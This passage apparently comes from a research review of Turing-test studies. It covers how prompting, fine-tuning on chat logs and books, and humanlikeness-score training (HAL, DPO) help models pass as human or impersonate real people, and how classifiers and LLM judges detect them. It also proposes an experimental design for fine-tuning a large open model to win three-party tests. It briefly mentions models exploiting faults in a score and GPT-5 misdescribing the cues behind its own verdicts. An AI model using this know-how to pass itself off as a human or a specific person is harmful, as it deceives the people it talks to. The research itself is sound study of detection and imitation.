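| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Prompt by the model itself; answer length matched to the human's | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | 36 people in Finland | 17 correct, 16 incorrect, 3 undecided |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Four small open models | General prompts, not written for the test | 3 minutes, in groups of four | 17 people, mostly from computing | 72% accuracy |
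| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 turns of a student's chats | 3, 10 or 110 turns | 236 readers of transcripts | 52%, 39% and 13% win rate |

To measure the effect of preparation, an experimenter has to vary the preparation while keeping the model and the test the same. Jones and Bergen came close to doing this with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. For each model, the best prompt scored roughly 40 points higher than the worst.

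Measuring the effect of the examination requires keeping the model and its preparation the same. Llama with the persona prompt scored nine points lower in fifteen-minute games than in five-minute ones, though this could be chance. GPT-4 scored 13 points lower at 10 turns than at 3, and every machine did worse against students than against Prolific workers. These comparisons suggest that a harder examination lowers scores, but by less than the largest gains from prompting.

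Comparing Temtsin's 3 per cent with GPT-4's 54 per cent in Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because the experiments differ in the version of GPT-4, the prompt, the number of witnesses, the time limit and the kind of interrogator. The Finnish and New Zealand studies are more useful to compare because both are three-party tests without a time limit. They show that removing the limit isn't enough for interrogators to identify every model, but they don't show whether ChatGPT 5.2 did better because it was a newer model, had a better prompt or gave answers of a more suitable length.

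Some indirect evidence suggests that weak preparation explains much of the New Zealand result. GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, won only 22 per cent of its games with a minimal prompt, even though the examination was short. In the Turing Hotel, people could also often spot badly prepared machines after three minutes in a group. The rest of the gap between 22 and 3 per cent could come from the longer talks, the formal prompt, the older model or something about the laboratory.

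A direct test would run one model with two prompts, Temtsin's and a persona that has already worked, each with a five-minute limit and with no limit. If the persona won 40 per cent of games without a limit and Temtsin's prompt won 3 per cent, poor preparation would explain most of the failure. If both won about 3 per cent without a limit but the persona won half of the five-minute games, Temtsin and colleagues would be right that the short limit had helped the machine avoid detection.

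## Experiments that fine-tune a model on human conversation and writing

Most of the experimenters so far worked on the prompt without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning is the other main way to remove an assistant's habits, and it sometimes works much better. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with models that were imitating somebody they knew. A small fine-tuned model passed 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the best prompted model.

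### From chat logs to training examples

Shi and colleagues began with the message histories of 12 people. They treated a gap of more than six hours as the end of a conversation and removed exchanges that were repetitive, one-sided or very long. Each of the person's remaining replies became a training example, with the conversation up to that point as the input and the reply as the target.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, did something similar with about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They merged messages that the same person sent within two minutes of each other, and paired a message with a reply only if the reply came within five minutes. They also removed many acknowledgements and other replies with little content. This left 12,151 conversations.

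Some of these choices would probably make a model less convincing as a witness in a Turing test. Merging consecutive messages turns three short ones into one long one, and a model that never sees "lol" or "yeah" as a complete reply will learn to write longer replies than most people do.

Both teams trained their models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the correction is the product of a *d* × *r* table and an *r* × *d* table, so it has 2*dr* adjustable numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, that is about 131,000 instead of 16.8 million. LoRA needs fewer computing resources than training all the weights, and it seems to harm the model less. Shi and colleagues noticed that models changed the subject at random more often when all the weights were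 trained, and Guo and colleagues found that training all the weights made their model substantially worse.

### Whose words are they?

A chat log includes messages from at least two people, and a volunteer can consent only for themselves. Shi and colleagues used only conversations with partners who had also agreed. Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game drew on a message archive involving 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. The researchers removed identifying details, did not train a model on the messages, and destroyed the processed archive afterwards.

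Training on published writing raises questions of permission and copyright. The team that trained a model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked his permission, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and trained a model on each author. They argue that such training should not count as fair use under American copyright law if people then use the model to emulate the author.

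A team that runs its own Turing tests can more easily ask participants, before the game, for permission to train on their messages.

### Imitation and training on a score

Fine-tuning on chat logs or books trains a model to imitate people, because it raises the probability of what a real person wrote whether or not those words would convince anybody. Even a model that perfectly imitated the human witnesses in a three-party test would win only half of its games against them, less than the 73 per cent that GPT-4.5 won with a persona prompt and no fine-tuning.

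To make a model do better than the average human witness, a team can score conversations for humanlikeness and train the model to produce high-scoring ones. However, the model may learn to exploit faults in the scoring. For example, if typos raise the score too much, the model will make too many of them.

### How HAL turned Turing-test transcripts into a score

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built a score of this kind from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party tests. They started with 1,116 games and dropped those in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, because they considered very short conversations obvious or uninformative. Interrogators had correctly picked the human in 54.6 per cent of the remaining 557 games.

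The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts were inconsistent and very often wrong. Hasan and colleagues therefore showed each pair of conversations to several language models and asked them to pick the human and write three to five statements about what had helped them decide. GPT-5 did best, with 64.8 per cent correct. Across all the games this produced 2,735 statements, many with the same meaning. Software grouped them into 53 clusters, which a language model condensed to 32 traits.

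GPT-5 then read each witness's messages separately and rated from 1 to 5 how well each trait described them. Hasan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers, to predict from these ratings whether the witness was human. With all 32 traits it was right 77.5 per cent of the time on games left out of the fitting. With only the 16 most heavily weighted traits it was right 77.1 per cent of the time, so they kept those. The score is

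score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*a*₁₆ − 2.662,

where *a* is the rating for a trait and *w* is its weight. The estimated probability that the witness is human is 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)). (The paper's equation labels this as the probability of an AI, but its results make sense only the other way round.)

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | +1.37 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation and informal grammar | +0.71 |
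| Writes in lower case | +0.47 |
| Admits not knowing something | +0.12 |
| Uses emojis and playful spellings | −0.25 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

A witness's rating for brief, casual replies affects the score most. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds 2.75 to the score, which multiplies the estimated odds that the witness is human by about 16.

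The negative weights look strange, since few people would call natural phrasing a sign of a machine. One reason may be that the traits overlap, so each weight shows only what a trait adds once the other 15 are known. The machines' prompts may be another reason. If a persona prompt makes a model more playful and idiomatic than real students are, those traits become evidence of a machine in these transcripts. With different prompts, some of the weights might well change sign.

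Using the score to win Turing tests has a more basic problem. Hasan and colleagues fitted the weights to predict who was really human, but a witness wins when the interrogator picks it as the human. These targets are very different when interrogators are right only 55 per cent of the time. A model that scores well may resemble real people in ways that interrogators miss or even hold against it. Fitting the weights to interrogators' verdicts would make more sense for raising a win rate.

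The 77 per cent accuracy is probably a little too high as well, because GPT-5's statements about what gives a machine away came from the same games. But the score also worked on 146 medical conversations from another study, where human conversations scored 3.02 points higher on average than those with an AI (95 per cent interval 2.50 to 3.54). The AI in that study was GPT-3.5, an old model, and the human conversations were about 50 per cent longer, so the two kinds may have been easy to tell apart.

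### Training on ranked conversations

To produce conversations for training a model, Hasan and colleagues next created 1,800 fictional patients, each with a biography, an illness and a reason for seeing a doctor. Language models wrote seven doctor-patient dialogues for each patient, and GPT-5 rated them on the 16 traits. From the 21 possible pairs of dialogues for each patient, Hasan and colleagues kept only those whose scores were at least half a standard deviation apart. This left 7,175 pairs in total, each with a preferred dialogue and a rejected one.

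They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the pairs. An older approach instead trains a separate reward model to predict which text people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward.

For each pair, let *r*₊ be the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the preferred dialogue has become since training began, and let *r*₋ be the same for the rejected one. The penalty is

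−ln σ(β(*r*₊ − *r*₋)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

At the start, *r*₊ and *r*₋ are both zero, so the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred dialogue *e*⁵ (about 150) times more probable and the rejected one *e*⁵ times less probable. Then *r*₊ − *r*₋ is 10, and with β = 0.1, the value Hasan and colleagues used, the penalty falls to 0.31. The factor of 150 is spread over the whole preferred dialogue, so if it has 300 words, each word becomes less than 2 per cent more probable on average.

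The penalty flattens as the gap grows, so training changes the model less and less. A larger β makes the penalty flatten sooner and keeps the model closer to the original.

Hasan and colleagues trained seven open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on four H100 graphics processors. Most models' scores rose throughout training, and larger models didn't clearly gain more than smaller ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, the ratings for brevity changed most. The ratings for several other traits became less varied, which suggests the model's characters were growing more alike. This would hardly matter to an interrogator who meets the witness once, but returning players on a public site might learn to recognise it.

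### A modest gain in medical role-play

To test whether people noticed the difference, Hasan and colleagues recruited 69 people through Prolific. Each participant played a doctor and talked to two chatbots side by side, both of which had the same patient to play. After at least two turns with each, they said which one felt more human, and whether this was certain or likely, or called it a tie. There were 326 valid comparisons between three models:

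| Model | Comparisons | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, after HAL training | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

(The paper calls the untrained version "Base", but it is an ordinary assistant model.)

Every comparison was between two chatbots, so the scores measure which one seemed more human, not whether either would pass a Turing test against humans. The scores also aren't ordinary win rates, because they depend on how confident each verdict was. A "certain" verdict gave the preferred model 1 point, a "likely" one gave it 0.75 and its rival 0.25, and a tie gave each 0.5.

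The gain from training is 8 points. Hasan and colleagues give no margin of error, but with about 200 comparisons per model the margin should be roughly 7 to 10 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

The published totals also don't show how the trained Qwen did against the untrained one, which is the most important comparison. The number of comparisons for each model implies that 108 of them put these two directly against each other. The totals would fit a tie in those 108 if the trained version scored 72 per cent against GPT-4o-mini and the untrained one 58 per cent. The paper's Elo ratings, which work like chess ratings, suggest that the trained version would score about 55 per cent against the untrained one. If so, the training made a small improvement that people could sometimes notice.

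A patient talking to a doctor also behaves differently from a student chatting with a stranger. Patients have to describe their symptoms, and they expect the doctor to lead. Training on doctor-patient conversations may do little to prepare a witness for an interrogator who asks about its weekend or types nonsense.

Even so, other teams can copy HAL's procedure and improve it. They could fit the score to interrogators' verdicts, train on small talk instead of medical visits, and compare the result with real people.

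### Passing as a particular person

Shi and colleagues came closer to a Turing test. Each of their 114 participants knew at least one of the 12 people the models imitated. A participant chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that they had talked to the real person. The software matched the speed of the model's replies to the real person's typing speed.

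The prompted models had a sample of 15 to 38 real messages to imitate. The fine-tuned models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Most systems also had a "memory", a set of summaries of the person's past conversations. Software picked relevant summaries during the chat.

| Witness | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
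| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| Llama-8B, 500 training examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama-8B, 4,000 training examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama-8B, full training data, no memory | 42% |
| Llama-8B, full training data, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The best fine-tuned model's 19-point lead over the best prompted one is unlikely to be chance (95 per cent interval about 7 to 32 points). The lead is also impressive because the fine-tuned model was much less capable in other respects. Pass rates were higher with more training examples. Adding memory to the model trained on the full data raised its pass rate by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Models trained on only 500 examples tied with the best prompted ones on pass rate, although Shi and colleagues say they could exceed them.

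The experiment compared fine-tuning with prompted models that were weaker than they could have been. All the prompted models were often too enthusiastic, the sort of fault that Jones and Bergen's Dragon prompt was written to remove. A few rounds of revising the prompts might have closed part of the gap. No prompted version of Llama-8B took part, so the experiment can't show how much fine-tuning improved that model.

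The fine-tuned models had a fault of their own. They abruptly changed the subject or their opinion in the middle of a chat. Shi and colleagues think this comes from the training data. Friends often write about things that have just happened to them, such as a late bus or a match on television, but the log doesn't record the event that prompted the message, so the model learns to change the subject for no apparent reason. Training on chats between strangers in a Turing test should cause less of this, because the two people share little besides the conversation.

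### What strangers don't notice

Guo and colleagues compared friends with strangers as judges. They gave the same 60 prompts to their volunteer and to five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B. Some prompts were small talk ("What news did you see recently?"), and others asked for personal opinions. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

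The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any system's reply. They ranked systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant old messages and adds them to the prompt, above retrieval alone in 69 per cent of comparisons and above fine-tuning alone in 61 per cent. Fine-tuning mostly helped with the style of everyday chat, while retrieval helped with opinions, since style alone doesn't show whether somebody likes big cities.

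The strangers, by contrast, chose a system that had a memory of old messages but no fine-tuning significantly more often than they chose the real person. They could not recognise the volunteer's habits, and they may have preferred a fuller or friendlier answer.

This small study had only one volunteer, and the judges read single replies and couldn't ask follow-up questions. But interrogators in an ordinary Turing test, like these judges, don't know the person being imitated. If the result holds up in conversation, a team would waste effort by copying one person's habits closely, because the interrogators have nothing to compare them with. It would do better to train on messages from many people for a generally human style and put the facts about the character in the prompt.

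### Imitating a philosopher and thirty novelists

Researchers were fine-tuning models to imitate people well before these chat experiments. The Dennett project fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the philosophical writing of Daniel Dennett. An early report, *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel), compared several ways to do this, in consultation with Dennett. For the main experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the fine-tuned model. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

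Experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had expected 80 per cent. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48 per cent of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than the 20 per cent they would get by guessing.

The experts picked Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time, far above the 20 per cent expected by chance with five answers to choose from. They chose each machine answer about 12 per cent of the time on average, roughly a quarter as often as Dennett's. If that ratio held in a choice between two answers, experts would pick Dennett's about 81 per cent of the time. The model was therefore convincing to people who didn't know his work, but much less convincing to experts. All the machine answers came from the fine-tuned model, so the experiment can't show how well GPT-3 would have done with only a prompt.

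Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

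For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. Each training example asked for a passage with that content in the author's style, and the target was the real passage. The same method would work for chat messages or any other text, because a model writes the missing prompts.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the differences sound larger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability *p*, the second odds are the reciprocal of the first, so the ratio is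 (*p*/(1 − *p*))². An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to a probability of 74 per cent, which the paper also gives, and not to a preference of eight to one. The table converts all eight ratios to probabilities.

| Readers and question | Machine chosen, prompted | Machine chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
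| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning most changed the opinions of the judges who knew most about writing. General readers already found the prompted passages about as good as the human ones, so a study with only general readers would have missed much of what was wrong with prompting. Something similar may happen in Turing tests, where Jones and Bergen's students were harder to fool than their Prolific workers.

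The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. But the results are similar for the 30 authors who appeared in both conditions. For 29 of them, readers chose the machine more often for style after fine-tuning, with a median gain of 34 points. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage for the comparison, so the results for individual authors are much less reliable than the overall pattern.

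How much an author had written made almost no difference to how well the model did. Training the model and then generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Fine-tuning seems to help partly by removing the clichés that mark a model's prose. Detection software flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

The readers didn't have to decide which passage a human had written, and they couldn't question the author. A model that imitates Atwood's prose well may still be recognizable as a machine in conversation, for example when a stranger asks what it had for lunch.

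### The Personal Imitation Game

The closest thing to a three-party test of an imitation of a real person is the Personal Imitation Game run by Wellyanto and colleagues, though it did not use fine-tuning. An interrogator shares a chat room with two hidden players for up to ten minutes. One player, the target, is a friend of the interrogator, and the other pretends to be that friend. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to keep people from just asking about shared memories.

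When all the players were human, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance at that sample size. The interrogators were friends of the players but apparently found it hard to recognise them in a conversation about an elephant.

The machine version imitated the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt contained his results on a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. For every reply, the software also added the 50 most relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. The machine won 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also pretending to be the author. It won 7 of 20 against the author himself, with a 95 per cent interval for the win rate of about 18 to 57 per cent. There were too few rounds to tell whether the machine was more convincing than his friends or less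 convincing than he was.

The interrogators also didn't know that a machine might be playing. They were looking for the wrong friend, and only 6 of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. People who expect a machine would probably ask different questions.

Many participants complained that the machine exaggerated the author's style. It used too many emojis, repeated the same greeting, and said "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. Fine-tuning might help. A written profile can include a phrase someone uses, but it is hard to describe when and how often they use it. Thousands of real replies contain that information, and training would penalize a model for overusing the phrase.

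### What a three-party test of a fine-tuned model would need

None of these studies put a model fine-tuned to pass as human into a three-party test with a live human witness. Participants in the HAL study compared machines with each other, Shi and colleagues ran a two-party test, and the judges in the Guo, Dennett and Chakrabarty studies read finished texts. The three-party test is the obvious next experiment, and most of what it needs already exists.

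A team can download the weights of an open model and train them however it likes. Llama-3.1-405B would be a good choice because it has already won 56 per cent of its three-party games with a persona prompt, which gives the team a baseline for fine-tuning. The published transcripts could supply the first training data. Jones and Bergen's five-minute study has 1,023 games, and if the human witness sent about four messages in each, that gives roughly 4,000 human replies to an interrogator. Shi and colleagues saw a clear effect with that many examples, although each of their training sets came from a single person.

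Computing power is a bigger obstacle for a model of this size. Training Llama-8B cost Shi and colleagues less than $5. Hasan and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion weights by compressing each weight to half a byte, which reduced the model to about 36 gigabytes, small enough for a single H100. At the same compression, the 405-billion-weight model takes up about 200 gigabytes before training starts, so a team would have to split it across several processors.

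Interrogators' verdicts usually can't be used directly for DPO. Every three-party game produces a chosen witness and a rejected one, but DPO compares two responses to the same input, and the interrogator usually says different things to the two witnesses. One solution is to train a scoring model on the verdicts, generate several replies to the same message, and rank them by score.

A team that fine-tunes a closed model can only do what the developer allows. When Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their study, GPT-4o was the only one of their three models that outsiders could fine-tune through the developer's service. Such a service may accept example replies but not preference pairs, and the team has to send its participants' messages to the company. The company can also retire the model before anyone repeats the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Before collecting any data, a team should check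 what the developer offers and what its rules permit.

To find out what fine-tuning adds, the team would need to test four versions of the same model: the original and the fine-tuned weights, each with a minimal prompt and with a persona prompt. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 56 to 66 per cent, each version would need to play about 370 games, about one and a half times as many as Llama played with its persona prompt in the five-minute study. The most interesting version may be the fine-tuned model with the minimal prompt. If it won about 56 per cent of its games, fine-tuning would have worked about as well as the persona prompt, and the model would no longer need that prompt to reach the same win rate.

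## Tests judged by classifiers and language models

A team that revises its prompt 30 times can't run hundreds of games with people after every revision, so it needs a faster way to tell whether a change helped. Software can sort thousands of transcripts into human and machine in an afternoon, and some of these automatic judges are now far more accurate than people. Their accuracy doesn't make them good substitutes for people, because they often detect different machines than people do.

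### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

One kind of automatic judge is a classifier, a program trained on labelled texts to tell people's writing from the machine's, then tested on texts it hasn't seen. It has a big advantage over a human interrogator because its training data usually includes thousands of examples of the machine's writing.

The other kind of judge is a general language model instructed to read a transcript and identify who is human. It needs no labelled examples, so a team can use it on a new system immediately, but its judgements rest only on what it learned in its original training about how machines write.

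With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a judge that guesses is right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy is different from the pass rate, which is the share of texts judged to be human. If a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of the texts of each kind, the machine's pass rate is 20 per cent and the human pass rate is 80 per cent.

### Imitating users of X, Bluesky and Reddit

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a trained classifier to compare several ways of preparing a model. They took 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. They then gave a model the message the user had answered and asked it to write a one-sentence reply in that user's style.

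Pagan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion weights, and the ninth was Llama-3.1-70B. Four of the nine were base models. The judge was a classifier built on BERT, an older language model used to analyse text rather than write it. They mixed the machine replies with an equal number of human messages, trained the classifier on part of the mixture and tested it on the rest. They did this three times and averaged the results.

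The simplest prompt asked only for a concise reply. The table shows the steps the researchers then added, each on top of the last, and how each changed the judge's accuracy. A drop in accuracy means the replies became harder to detect.

| Added to the system | Change in the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A persona description of the user, written by GPT-4o | None, or slightly up |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies, as style examples | Down about 2 to 6 points |
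| Earlier posts by the user that resemble the message | Down about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the whole training set | Down for some models, up for others |

With only the persona description, the judge was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. The best combination for each model usually lowered the judge's accuracy by about 10 points, to between 75 and 85 per cent for the base models. Replies on X were the hardest to detect.

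Finally, each model wrote 20 replies to every message, and a second classifier picked the one most likely to pass as human. This typically lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, though no model brought it down to 50 per cent. The drop probably explains why the paper's introduction and discussion give an overall accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent.

Part of this accuracy may come from the set-up, which required the models to write one sentence, while people on Reddit can write as much as they like. Word count was one of the strongest cues on Reddit and Bluesky.

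### Why the persona description hardly helped

Differences between the personas may explain why these results seem to contradict Jones and Bergen, whose persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate with human interrogators. GPT-4o's descriptions covered a user's interests, communication style and usual topics, while Jones and Bergen's prompt gave rules for typing, such as never ending a sentence with a full stop. Ten real replies show a model how a user writes, which it would otherwise have to guess from being told that the user is sarcastic and follows tax policy. The simplest prompt also already asked for brevity, which is one of the most useful things a persona can add.

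Fine-tuning helped the assistant models most, but it made some of the base models much easier to detect. This makes sense if fine-tuning works mainly by removing an assistant's habits, which a base model doesn't have. Fine-tuning was added last, to a prompt that already contained examples and context, so the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with prompting when each is used alone.

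The base models were almost always the hardest to detect, and Llama-3.1-70B was no harder to detect than the small ones. This is the best evidence so far for the LessWrong commenter's proposal to go back to a base model, although writing one reply is much easier than keeping up a five-minute chat.

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each reply was in meaning to what the user had written, on a scale where 1 is the same and 0 is unrelated. The best combinations made the replies harder to detect, but median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. A witness in a Turing test doesn't have to give the same answer as a particular person, so this drop is harmless unless the replies stop fitting the question. The BERT judge might not detect that problem, because it was used to classify replies, not to check whether they made sense as answers.

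### Language models as judges of finished games

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party games, the same 557 that Hasan and colleagues used to build HAL's trait score. A judge read both conversations in a game and had to pick the one with the human witness.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, did best, scoring 89.4 per cent when it saw only the witnesses' messages. It relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also uses word probabilities, scored 46.3 per cent. A team that tried only DetectGPT might have concluded that the machines wrote like people. One judge's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, as is the failure of a single prompt.

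Accuracy also depends on whether the judge sees one text or a pair. When GPTZero judged the dialogues one at a time, it was right 77.4 per cent of the time. If a judge's scores for human and machine texts follow normal distributions of equal width, with means *d* standard deviations apart, its accuracy is Φ(*d*/2) for single texts and Φ(*d*/√2) for pairs, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. An accuracy of 77.4 per cent for single texts gives a *d* of 1.5, which predicts about 86 per cent for pairs. So most of GPTZero's improvement from 77.4 to 89 per cent comes from seeing both witnesses, and the 89 per cent isn't directly comparable with the BERT judge's accuracy on single replies.

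The best language models did worse than GPTZero overall, and the table shows where they lost accuracy.

| Judge | All games | Machine without persona prompt | Machine with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The games without a persona include ELIZA, which both models caught every time. Leaving ELIZA out lowers Opus's 95.8 per cent only to about 95, so the persona prompt does seem to fool these models as well as people. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same with and without a persona, but it was right about ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of a language-model detector than an AI detector.

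More reasoning before the verdict made little difference to Opus's score, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63 to 58 per cent with its longest reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39.9 per cent, too low to be chance, so it must have responded to a real difference between humans and machines but linked it to the wrong one.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the machines they judged, and their training data may have included text from those machines. They may do worse against witnesses of their own generation. They also read questions people had written to expose a machine, which an ordinary conversation wouldn't contain.

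### The cues that separate people from models and the cues that judges use

Judges can fail because the texts don't differ, or because the judges don't use the differences that exist. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They used Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short story, for example about a lie or a misunderstanding, and explain a character's behaviour. They paired correct human answers with correct answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5, so that nobody could identify the source by spotting a mistake in reasoning.

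A total of 3,824 people each judged one pair. Some had to find the machine's answer and the others the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each for pairs that included its own answers. Zhao and colleagues scored the judges with a measure of sensitivity,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is how often a judge chose the first answer when it was the right one, *F* is how often the judge chose the first answer when it was the wrong one, and *z* is the inverse of Φ. Guessing gives 0, and a negative score means the judge was usually wrong.

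| Machine answers from | Judge | *d*′ when looking for the machine | *d*′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

For a judge that doesn't favour either position, the share of correct verdicts is roughly Φ(*d*′/2). People who looked for GPT-5's answer were therefore right about 65 per cent of the time, and people who looked for the human's answer only about 55 per cent. This difference is strange, because finding one of the two answers also identifies the other. It suggests that a machine's win rate in a three-party test could depend on whether the interrogator has to pick the human or the machine.

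A simple statistical model could still tell human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. It used 12 features, including length, typos and punctuation. The texts therefore contained enough information to tell the two apart, and people mostly failed to do so because they didn't use the right cues.

GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than the human ones and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were not longer than the human ones, but their denser punctuation and, again, lack of typos distinguished them. People who judged GPT-5 still relied a good deal on length, though it no longer helped them identify the model. Among judges looking for the machine, frequent chatbot users made better use of punctuation and typos.

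To measure how well a judge used the cues, Zhao and colleagues compared two lists of weights. The list *e* contains the weights that best predict who really wrote an answer, and *r* contains those that best predict the judge's choice. Their alignment is the cosine similarity

*e*·*r* / (|*e*||*r*|),

which is 1 if the judge weighs the cues correctly and −1 if it reverses them. People's alignment was 0.78 and 0.70 in the two tasks with GPT-4 but only 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5, while GPT-5's own was 0.92 in both. GPT-4's alignment was −0.76 when it looked for the human, because it took longer answers for human ones and so tended to choose its own.

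GPT-5 was much worse at explaining its choices. It named many of the features that predicted its verdicts but often got their direction wrong. For instance, it described greater detail as a sign of a machine, but it was more likely to judge a witness human when the witness gave more detail. If a language model's explanation cites too much detail, a team should change the level of detail and see whether the verdicts change, rather than rewrite the prompt based on the explanation alone.

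GPT-5 had no instruction to pass as human in this study, and the judges read single written answers. A persona prompt that asks for typos and little punctuation would weaken two of the strongest cues.

### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 small tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 automatic ones. Three of their six tasks used language. In these, people and models described images, answered a cue word with the first word that came to mind, or held a text conversation. Judges looked at one example at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

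In the preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, people correctly identified 66 per cent of the humans and 47 per cent of the machines in the conversation task, an average of about 57 per cent. They also averaged 57 per cent for image captions and 53 per cent for word associations. People did poorly even though many of the models were old and weak, including BlenderBot and versions of GPT-3.

The main automatic judge was a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. Software turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and the classifier used the boundary that best separated human texts from machine texts. It correctly identified 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions without access to the images. It also did much better than people on word associations. In conversations, it correctly identified 65 per cent of the humans and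 67 per cent of the machines, although it was given only one sentence at a time while people read the whole exchange.

Much of this advantage came from the amount of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on only as many labelled examples as people saw in a version with feedback, it did about as well as people on conversations and worse on captions. When they left one model's sentences out of the training data and tested the classifier on them, it did slightly worse than people who read whole conversations. A classifier trained on an earlier witness may therefore not recognise a new one.

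ChatGPT judged conversations poorly when its prompt contained no example. With one labelled conversation in the prompt, it identified 59 per cent of the humans and 56 per cent of the machines, so even with an example, the judge is worth improving before a team relies on it.

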